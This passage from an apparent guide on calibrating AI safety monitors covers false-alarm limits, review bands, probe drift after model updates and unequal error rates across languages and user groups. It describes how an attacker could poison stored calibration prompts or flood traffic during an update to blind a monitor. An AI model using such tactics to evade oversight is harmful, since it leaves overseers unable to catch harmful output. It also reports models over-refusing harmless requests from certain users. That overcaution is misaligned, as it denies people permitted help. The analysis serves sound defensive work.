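A company can avoid weighting the two errors by deciding how many false alarms it will tolerate and catching as many harmful requests as it can within that limit. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their main classifiers, setting each threshold so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real and mostly harmless conversations with ChatGPT.

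Such a limit is easy to explain and needs no labelled attacks. It also makes comparisons fair, because every classifier annoys the same share of users. Kramár and colleagues tried a hard limit too but found it confusing, because a tiny change in the false positive rate could make an acceptable probe unacceptable.

The limit holds only for the traffic that the company used to set it. Two of Anthropic's systems each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, but they flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The same threshold can also produce different false refusal rates in different models. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal signals for routing tokens between its components. Its threshold, chosen to keep false refusals low, was 0.4 for two models that accept images, but one refused 5.5% of safe requests and the other 12%. The company can change such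 a threshold without retraining anything, but it has to measure the result for each model.

A fixed limit on false alarms still implies a judgment about how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unwarranted refusal, even if nobody has written it down. Suppose that doubling the limit from 0.1% to 0.2% would catch two more of the 100 harmful requests in the blocking example and cause 1,000 more false alarms. A company that keeps the limit at 0.1% is treating one harmful answer as less bad than 500 unwarranted refusals.

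### Harms too large to price

A critic might accept the cost rule for customer service but reject it for biological weapons. Nobody can defend a figure for how many unwarranted refusals are as bad as one epidemic, and a huge figure makes the rule unusable. If unsafe compliance is a billion times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, the threshold is a one-in-a-billion chance that complying is unsafe. No probe can establish that a request is that safe, so the company would have to refuse everything.

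C_u is the average cost of one harmful answer, which is far below the cost of its worst possible outcome. If a catastrophe is a billion times as bad as an unwarranted refusal, and one harmful answer in a million causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, then C_u is 1,000 times the cost of an unwarranted refusal. Nobody knows the real probability for any weapon, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that every harmful answer causes a catastrophe.

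Declining to say how much worse a harmful answer is than an unwarranted refusal doesn't help either, since every threshold implies a ratio, as the example of the fixed limit shows. A rough range is often enough. The lifting monitor above is worth using only if a harmful answer is less than 53 times as bad as an unwarranted refusal. Anyone who thinks an answer about nerve agents is worse than that can rule the monitor out for chemistry without deciding whether the answer is a thousand or a million times as bad.

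The objection is valid against using the same error weights for every subject. For the few subjects where the harm could be catastrophic, a company can set a limit on misses first, then reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows, and keep weighing the two errors against each other for everything else. Cunningham and colleagues did roughly this in the first stage of their two-guard system, choosing a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks and accepting that about a tenth of ordinary traffic would need a second check.

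### A band for review

A company doesn't have to answer or refuse straight away. If a further check costs C_v and always gets the right result, the check is worth running whenever it costs less than both alternatives:

C_v < p × C_u and C_v < (1 − p) × C_r

The band for review therefore runs from p = C_v / C_u to p = 1 − C_v / C_r. With C_r = 1, C_u = 1,000 and C_v = 0.1, the company should check every request with a probability of harm between 0.01% and 90%. The band narrows as the cost of a check rises, and it disappears once a check costs about as much as an unwarranted refusal, because refusing is then always cheaper than checking. A second classifier, as in a cascade, can easily cost less than an unwarranted refusal, but a human reviewer often costs more unless the user badly needs the answer.

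Real checks make mistakes, and a monitor's errors don't always fall among its uncertain scores. Hu sent the half of the items on which each model was least confident to an imagined human reviewer and measured the error rate on the rest. The error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5 32B, but only from about 32% to 24.7% for OLMo 2 7B, which made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

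*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a review band on public benchmarks. The guardrail allows requests with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and also examines the model's answer when the score falls in between. At the original settings, it suppressed 4.0% of safe prompts and let the model answer 18.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Choosing all the thresholds together, within the same 4.0% limit, reduced the share of unsafe prompts answered to 12.5%, with only 3.0% of all requests going to review.

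The gain looks smaller on prompts not used for tuning. The researchers chose thresholds that kept refusals of safe prompts within a 10% limit, but the refusal rate on new safe prompts was 14.0%. The best policy with a review band sent nothing to review, and it performed the same as the policy without one. When someone tunes several thresholds on a few hundred prompts, some of the improvement will probably disappear on new prompts.

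### Guarantees on false alarms

A company can guard against that kind of disappointment by setting a threshold slightly more cautious than the one it would choose from its data alone. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to do so. Both need a target false-alarm rate ε and a set of n harmless examples that resemble future traffic.

The first method controls the average false alarm rate, taken over all the sets of examples that the company might have collected. It picks the threshold that flags as much as possible while

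(false alarms among the n examples + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold can flag at most nine of them. For a target of 0.1%, the company needs at least 999 examples, and with only 999 the threshold cannot flag any.

A guarantee on the average false alarm rate still allows an unlucky company to exceed the target. So the second method calculates an upper limit on the true false alarm rate that holds with, say, 95% confidence, and requires that limit to be below ε. An ordinary binomial calculation then allows about four flags among the 1,000 examples instead of nine. Meeting a target of 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless examples with no flags. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the second method when a single violation would have serious consequences and the company has enough data.

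A monitor that checks an answer as the model writes it has many chances to raise a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues count a harmless answer as a false alarm if any of its steps crosses the threshold, so their guarantee on the false alarm rate covers the whole answer. In tests on two collections of harmful conversations, the false alarm rates stayed within their targets. The monitor caught close to 100% of the harmful conversations in one collection, using a detector trained for it, but below 80% in the other, using scores from Llama Guard. A guarantee on false alarms holds even if the scores are poor, but the monitor then catches fewer harmful answers.

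The same arithmetic gives the amount of evidence needed to lift refusals safely. In the earlier example, when wrongly lifting a refusal was 1,000 times as bad as leaving an unwarranted one in place, the monitor could lift at most 0.05% of the warranted refusals. To guarantee that on average, a company would need nearly 1,900 reviewed harmful requests that the model had refused, and the monitor would have to leave every one of those refusals in place. For 95% confidence, the company would need about 5,600 such requests, whereas Chang and colleagues used 100.

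Like the limits in Chang and colleagues' monitor, all these guarantees hold only for requests that resemble the examples. In their test of Qwen3 4B, 9% of new harmless prompts scored above the blocking threshold of 0.70, although their method should have limited that share to about 4%. Chance may explain part of the gap, since they set the threshold using only 75 harmless prompts, but the test prompts may also have been harder. Attackers can void a guarantee, but so can users whose harmless requests differ from the average, or a company that updates its own model.

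### When the model changes under the probe

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version without changing the probes or their thresholds. In the worst case, switching from the base version of Mistral 7B to the version trained to follow instructions raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

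AUROC can stay the same while more harmless requests are flagged, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If an update raises every score by the same amount, harmful requests still outscore harmless ones as often as before, but more harmless requests exceed the old threshold. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If the average then rises by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above it, and 15% of harmless requests exceed it. Detection also improves, because the harmful scores have risen too. In the Mistral case, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% to 79.1%.

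A change in the spread of the scores can do similar damage. If the average stayed the same but the bell curve became 50% wider, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 6%. Shire and Kim predicted the change in the false positive rate from the new average and spread together, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 cases. Using the average alone, they came that close in 73%. When the rate had clearly changed, the prediction from both was that close in 77% of cases. The calculation used scores from after the update, so it can explain a change in the rate but can't forecast it.

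A routine update is less dangerous than the headline figure suggests. In the first group of nine comparisons, mostly steps from a base model to an instruction-following one, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, which covered later releases and training stages, it doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. The fall is more worrying than a rise because users would have noticed fewer mistaken blocks, but not necessarily that more harmful prompts were getting through. Between two releases of Mistral's instruction-following model, the false positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

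Safety training can make a frozen probe flag far more harmless requests. Shire and Kim briefly trained one base model further on different datasets. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they ran each kind of training only once. The probe can also flag more hard negatives. At one middle layer in the worst Mistral case, the share of XSTest's safe questions above the threshold rose from 5.3% to 48.0%.

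To find such damage, a company can keep the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, run them through the updated model and count how many score above it. This count flagged 93.6% of the damaged cases in the first group, across all the layers tested, and wrongly flagged about 11% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on changes in AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaged cases.

To repair the threshold, the company scores the same prompts with the updated model and moves the threshold to the point that 1% of them exceed. This requires no new labels, but it requires the prompts themselves, because the old scores are useless after an update. The repair returns the false positive rate to its target but doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

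A few harmful prompts among the stored ones can ruin the repair. With 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% threshold lies at about the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score higher than everything else, the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful requests. In four of the nine cases, five such prompts were enough to lower the detection rate by 10 percentage points.

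Using live traffic instead of the stored harmless prompts to reset the threshold is risky. The company could set the new threshold so that the same share of live requests exceeds it as before the update. But when harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic during the update, the false positive rate fell to less than a third of its target and the probe caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. An attacker could cause this by sending many harmful requests during the update. The company should therefore store the harmless prompts where neither users nor most staff can alter them.

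Shire and Kim tested only the kind of threshold that blocks answers. The lower threshold, which lifts refusals, controls the share of harmful requests that get through, so it can't be recalibrated with harmless prompts. If an update lowered the scores of harmful requests by the same 1.3 standard deviations, a threshold that used to lift 1% of warranted refusals would lift about 15%. In the earlier example, that would mean 900 harmful answers instead of 60. A company that lifts refusals needs a second protected set of harmful requests that its model refused. After each update, it should stop lifting refusals until it has re-scored those requests.

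## Setting thresholds for different groups of users

A threshold that works well on average can still flag too many harmless requests from particular groups of users, because their harmless requests tend to score higher. Suppose that the scores of harmless requests from most users follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Security professionals have to ask about malware and break-ins, so suppose that the scores of their harmless requests follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 1.5. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of harmless requests from most users and about 5.6% of those from security professionals.

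If professionals send 2% of all harmless requests, the overall false positive rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5.6% ≈ 0.21%

A company that watched only this average would not notice that professionals are wrongly flagged 56 times as often as other users and receive more than half of all the mistaken flags.

### What a separate threshold would cost

The obvious remedy is a higher threshold for professionals, but it also lets more harmful requests through. Suppose that harmful requests have a mean score of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, whoever sends them. For ordinary users, the threshold of 3.09 catches 82% of them. The company could set the professionals' threshold in several ways:

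| Rule for professionals | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged (%) | Harmful requests caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as everyone else | 3.09 | 5.6 | 82 |
| Same false positive rate as everyone else | 4.59 | 0.1 | 28 |
| Same probability of harm, if harmful requests are as common as elsewhere | 4.49 | 0.14 | 31 |
| Same probability of harm, if harmful requests are ten times as common | 3.57 | 1.9 | 67 |

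A score of 3.09 is much weaker evidence that a request is harmful if the user is a professional than if the user is an ordinary user. Harmful requests get that score 78 times as often as ordinary users' harmless requests, but only 2.3 times as often as professionals' harmless requests. A company that wants to treat equally risky requests the same way therefore needs a different score threshold for each group. The size of the difference depends on how common harmful requests are among professionals, which the company may not know.

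None of these rules gives professionals the same rates of both errors as other users, because the monitor is worse at telling professionals' harmless requests from harmful ones, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Researchers worked out the general problem in a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

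Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right. The reliability of a flag is its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that really are positive. It is tied to the base rate b, the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) by

FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula comes from counting correct and false flags. A monitor correctly flags b × (1 − FNR) of all requests. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones, so multiplying the two gives the false flags as a share of all requests. Dividing that by the share of harmless requests, 1 − b, gives the false positive rate.

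Suppose a monitor misses 5% of harmful requests and 10% of its flags are correct, both in ordinary traffic and among people who ask about hacking. If one ordinary request in 10,000 is harmful, the false positive rate is 0.0001 / 0.9999 × 9 × 0.95, or 0.09%. If one hacking request in 100 is harmful, it is 0.01 / 0.99 × 9 × 0.95, or 8.6%. Keeping the miss rate and the share of correct flags the same for both groups therefore makes the false positive rate about 100 times as high for people who ask about hacking.

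The gap was narrower in the COMPAS data, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the predictive value and miss rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would have to be 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They considered three conditions:

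- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that a tenth of the requests scored 0.1 are harmful.
- Harmless requests have the same average score in every group.
- Harmful requests have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the scores predict perfectly. The reason takes one line of algebra. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so with N as the average score of its harmless requests and H as that of its harmful ones,

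N = b / (1 − b) × (1 − H)

If two groups have the same H but different base rates, their values of N must differ, unless H is 1 and N is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can hold even approximately only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the scores are nearly perfect.

Equal base rates don't guarantee equal errors either. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more high-risk people. A single threshold produces more false positives in that group.

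### One standard of risk or equal false positive rates

A company can't hold every measure equal across groups, so it must choose which to equalize. Corbett-Davies and colleagues argue for a single threshold on the probability of harm. The cost rule sets the threshold according to how bad each of the two errors is, so if the errors are equally bad for everyone, the threshold should be the same too. If thresholds differ between groups, the company will refuse some people who are less risky than others it lets through.

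One study used records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to estimate the effect of equalising false positive rates between black and white defendants, assuming that courts detain 30% of defendants before trial. Equalising the rates would have increased violent crime by released defendants by about 7% compared with a single threshold, and 14% of the people detained would have been low-risk. But among defendants who went on to commit no violent crime, the single threshold would have detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

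One argument for equal false positive rates is that a malware analyst hasn't done anything to deserve more refusals than a novelist, even if criminals ask questions similar to the analyst's. Equal false positive rates are also easier to check, because a company can measure them with harmless requests alone, whereas a single standard of risk requires knowing how common harmful requests are in each group.

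Estimates of risk can be biased as well. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call one form of this label bias. If the police arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence, a model that predicts arrests will overstate the risk that black defendants pose. Labels for text can also be biased. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) cite a 2019 experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. If the labels exaggerate how often a group's requests are harmful, applying a single standard of risk carries that error into every decision.

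Decisions based on accurate probabilities can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood. Its scores may be calibrated even though it turns away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods where the average risk is high. Similarly, if a monitor gave every question about malware the same score, that score could match the average risk exactly while the monitor blocked every malware analyst.

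In the example above, equalising the false positive rates cuts detection among professionals from 82% to 28%. Professionals benefit from this change, but cyberattacks mostly hurt other people. Anyone who can pass as a professional also benefits from the weaker detection.

Separate score thresholds are compatible with either view. They can equalise false positive rates across groups, or they can hold every group to the same standard of risk when the same score indicates different risks in different groups. They can also reflect how much harm a wrong refusal does, so a refusal that leaves someone helpless during a break-in justifies a higher threshold than one that spoils a hobby project.

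For most deployers, a single standard of risk is the better default, with score thresholds adjusted so that the standard holds in each group. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes the formal version, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group on a list. A company should also cap the false positive rate for each group. If a group's rate exceeds the cap, the company should look for a better monitor or a less disruptive intervention, such as a fallback, before raising the threshold.

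### Language

The best evidence of unequal errors concerns language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) compared refusals in 23 languages by three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages that are common on the web, such as English and German, but only 43.9% in six that are rare there, such as Swahili and Khmer. In those six languages, they also refused an average of 9.8% of harmless requests.

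A harmfulness direction computed from the common languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare ones, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85, so the models hadn't simply failed to recognise harm. But harmful requests scored lower in the rare languages than in the common ones, so fewer reached the range at which the models refuse.

Harmful requests tend to score lower in Swahili than in English, so a threshold set in English will miss many of the Swahili ones. The lower scores are just as dangerous when a monitor lifts refusals for requests that score below a second, lower threshold, because it can lift the refusal of a harmful Swahili request whose English translation would have stayed refused.

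Aziz and colleagues reset the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each rare language, then steered the models towards or away from refusal based on the new threshold. Refusals rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. That is a good result for 64 prompts per language, though the model that labelled the refusals tended to overcount them.

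The averages don't show that Qwen2.5 7B often made both errors in Yoruba. It originally refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The new threshold and steering raised refusals of harmful requests to 87.2%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones to 48.6%.

Sabadin and colleagues found the same kind of failure in guard models, which they tested on hate speech in 11 languages. They collected harmless statements that resemble hate, such as replies that quote it, and hateful statements without slurs or insults. Two of the three researchers work for a company in this field, but they used public test sets and open models. The results for Qwen3Guard 8B include these:

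| Language | Harmless statements flagged (%) | Hateful statements missed (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 |

Anyone who compared only false positives would conclude that the guard treats Hindi speakers best. In fact it hardly distinguishes hate from harmless speech in romanised Hindi and flags little of either. Moving from the 0.6-billion-parameter version of the guard to this one raised the average AUROC from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine of the languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi. A better model can thus widen the gap between languages. (Developers built these guards to judge requests to chatbots, so the tests fell outside their intended task.)

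*AfriGuard* (2026), a study of safety in African languages, warns that when a model writes a language poorly, its garbled output can be mistaken for a refusal. A deployer who counts such replies as refusals will overestimate the model's safety and will adjust the threshold to fix a problem that better training in that language would solve.

### Dialect and stated identity

Dialect can lead safety filters to block harmless prompts or miss harmful ones. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited the filters on image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than their Standard English equivalents, while Indian English made almost no difference. Prompts with a similar number of typing errors didn't have the same effect, so the filters were reacting to dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling.

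In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two chat models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, changing only the instruction that came with each sentence. The models refused more often when the user said he was a Black man, but hardly ever refused when the instruction was in African American English and didn't mention race.

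The models refused dialect prompts less often, but their replies to these prompts were also more negative about sensitive subjects. Haq and Saldías wrote the dialect instructions with a language model's help and didn't recruit native speakers. Their results show how the models react to obvious markers of dialect, which may differ from how the models treat people who speak it.

Some of the highest false refusal rates come from experiments that ask a model to answer as a certain kind of person. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports an average rate of 14.68% with these personas. For a white persona, the Llama models refused 41.49% of the time and Gemma 2 refused 5.92%. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found much lower rates in five small models, with a high of 4.01% for Llama 3.2 3B on a task that involved rating toxic text. The model and task seem to matter more than the persona.

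Other studies vary which group a request is about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests about Jews and Muslims more often than those about Christians or Taoists. Because these requests are harmful, the error is complying with them, and the groups with the fewest refusals are the least protected.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. If a test set contains more hateful prompts about one group than another, even a model that behaves perfectly will refuse more prompts about the first. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) corrected for this and found remaining gaps of at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, another open model.

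The clearest test of how users' stated education and nationality affect refusals was run on models that are now outdated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) put a short biography before ordinary science and trivia questions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and weak English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It withheld answers about nuclear power, anatomy and women's health that it gave to other users. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase, so the problem was avoidable even at the time.

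### Claims of a profession

Professionals often explain who they are, but doing so may make a model more likely to refuse. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused student defenders more often when the students said they were authorised. The effect was largest for requests containing a word such as "exploit", where an explanation was most needed. The models refused 28.7% of these requests without a statement of authorisation and 50.0% of those with one.

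Campbell and colleagues suggest that attackers claim authorisation so often that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious. This is reasonable, since any attacker can type "I'm on the blue team". A claimed role can therefore justify a different threshold only if someone verifies it outside the conversation.

### Thresholds set by verified role

Anthropic now sells one model with two sets of safeguards, in effect setting a different operating point for verified users. Its November 2026 announcement describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations and professionals that Anthropic has approved.

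For security work, the way in is a scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | such tests on power grids, flight systems and the like |
| Who can apply | individuals and organisations | organisations | organisations |
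| Approved users | no default limit | up to 75 | up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | two days | two weeks, but currently longer | none |

OpenAI took a similar approach earlier. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added access levels, and users at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with that of Anthropic, which was then giving about 40 organisations access to an early version of Mythos. Anthropic's scheme has since become more like OpenAI's.

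An identity check can reduce unwarranted refusals and harmful answers at the same time, because it adds information that the harm score lacks. In a hypothetical example with the same score curves as before, people who claim to be security professionals send a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. A check approves the senders of 90% of the harmless requests and 10% of the harmful ones, and the company then refuses at the same probability of harm for everyone.

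| | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 19,100 | 335 |
| With a check: approved users | 1,400 | 67 |
| With a check: everyone else | 11,600 | 86 |

Across the two groups combined, unwarranted refusals fall by about a third and harmful answers by more than half. But for honest professionals who fail the check or never apply, the share of harmless requests refused rises from 1.9% to 11.6%, because the company has reason to be more suspicious of people without approval.

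The company could instead leave the threshold for unapproved users where it was. Unwarranted refusals would then fall to about 3,300 in total, and harmful answers would rise slightly, to about 370. Where the harm is not catastrophic, this option seems much fairer to people who can't get approval.

Many people can't qualify for Anthropic's scheme, which isn't open to users of its free plan. A freelance penetration tester can get Defense Access but not permission for the offensive work the job consists of. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers, which rules out most one-person and new firms. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, also from October 2026, listed further grounds for refusing an organisation, including the legal environment it operates in, so some defenders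 will stay blocked because of where they work.

The check also burdens users who pass it. Individuals must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie, and Anthropic normally keeps approved users' data to look for misuse. This may be reasonable for someone who wants help with exploits, but it would be excessive for a student who asks how a known virus worked.

Two days is a short wait for a planned project, but the defenders whom Bianco describes need help within minutes during a break-in, so they would have to apply beforehand. Anthropic warns that even approved users should expect some blocks on work that their level allows.

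Users can still make false claims because a check establishes who they are but not what they intend. An approved employee can turn criminal, and a thief can take over an approved account. To address this, Anthropic requires secure logins, short-lived keys and, for the higher levels, background checks. These requirements reduce the risk from theft but add to the burden on small teams.

Verified access works best for a narrow set of dangerous tasks that belong to an identifiable profession. It is a poor remedy for a classifier that wrongly blocks ordinary questions, such as those about protein. A company with that problem should fix the classifier before it asks users to prove who they are.

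### Minors and people in crisis

Harmful answers and unwarranted refusals both do more damage to some users than to others. A dangerous answer about drugs or dieting may harm a teenager more easily than an adult, and a teenager who is refused may have nobody else to ask. Information about methods could hurt someone who is thinking about suicide, but so could a curt refusal.

Under the cost rule, a stricter threshold isn't automatically right for users for whom errors cost more. If both kinds of error cost ten times as much, their ratio stays the same and so does the threshold, but the company should spend more on making a better decision. Suppose an unwarranted refusal costs 1 for ordinary users and a human review costs 5. For ordinary users, refusing always costs less than a review. If an unwarranted refusal instead costs 10 and a harmful answer costs 10,000, a review is worthwhile whenever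 the probability of harm is between 0.05% and 50%.

A company can also give its monitor more options than blocking or allowing an answer. A person in crisis, for example, needs a reply that responds to their distress, leaves out dangerous details and offers a way to reach help. With only those two options, the person would get either dangerous details or no answer.

There is little direct evidence about how often these users are wrongly refused. The closest for minors comes from *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), in which language models answered a survey about abortion while playing 627 different people. Llama 3.1 8B refused for 61.2% of the personas who hadn't finished high school and 4.2% of those with some college education, while no other model refused. Some of the refusals described the request as involving a minor, so the model may have been responding to age, or treating a lack of education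 as a sign of youth.

A company should not guess users' ages from how they write, because adults with little schooling would get a child's restrictions and articulate teenagers would escape them. It can instead use an age that the user or a parent has given, or set rules for a whole product, such as a homework app. Where neither is possible, it should have the model write replies on health and self-harm that are safe for a young reader and still useful to an adult.

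### A procedure for a deployer

1. **Define the groups.** Use facts that people have supplied or that the request makes plain, such as its language, subject, product and any verified role. Don't infer race, religion or nationality from someone's writing. To learn how the system treats a dialect, test it with prompts from volunteers who speak it, which requires no labels on live users.

2. **Collect prompts from each group.** Native speakers or working professionals should write or check them, because translated prompts show how the system handles translations. Pair each harmless prompt with a harmful one in similar words, and have people who know the group judge both against the policy. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, when errors run at about 10%, it takes roughly 200 cases per group to detect a group that fares 10 points worse, and 800 to detect a gap of 5 points. Those numbers apply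 separately to harmless and harmful prompts.

3. **Measure both errors and their uncertainty.** For each group, report the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the AUROC. If a monitor errs on a share e of n prompts, the Wilson interval, which holds with 95% confidence when z = 1.96, runs between

   [e + z²/(2n) ± z × √(e(1 − e)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If the monitor flags 11 of 200 harmless prompts from security professionals, its true rate of false flags for that group is probably between 3.1% and 9.6%. If it flags none of the 200, the rate could still be as high as 1.9%. A sample of 200 prompts can therefore show that the monitor flags a group's harmless prompts far too often, but it can't confirm that the rate meets a target of 0.1%.

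Measured error rates can differ between groups by chance even when the true rates are the same. With ten groups of 100 prompts each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the best and worst groups will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Shuffling the results among the groups many times shows how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

4. **Find the cause, then choose.** If the AUROC is as good as elsewhere but the scores have shifted, reset the group's threshold. If the AUROC is low, as in romanised Hindi, a new threshold will only exchange one error for the other, and the group needs better training data or a second check. If the scores are sound and the group really does send more harmful requests, keep the common standard of risk and make mistakes cheaper, with a fallback or verified access. Write down which rates the company has chosen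 to equalise and why.

5. **Offer an appeal.** Tell users that a safeguard stopped the request and let them ask for another look without proving their identity. Anthropic invites users to report mistaken blocks and uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, but someone with urgent work also needs a decision on the request itself. Record how often reviewers overturn blocks in each group. Don't treat a lack of appeals as proof of good service, because the people whom a system serves worst may also be the least able to complain in its language.

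6. **Measure again after every change.** A new model, probe or policy can move one group's scores and leave the others alone. Keep each group's prompts out of training, add new ones regularly, and set an alarm on each group's rate. In the example at the start, if an update doubled the professionals' false positive rate to 11.2%, the overall rate would rise only from 0.21% to 0.32%.
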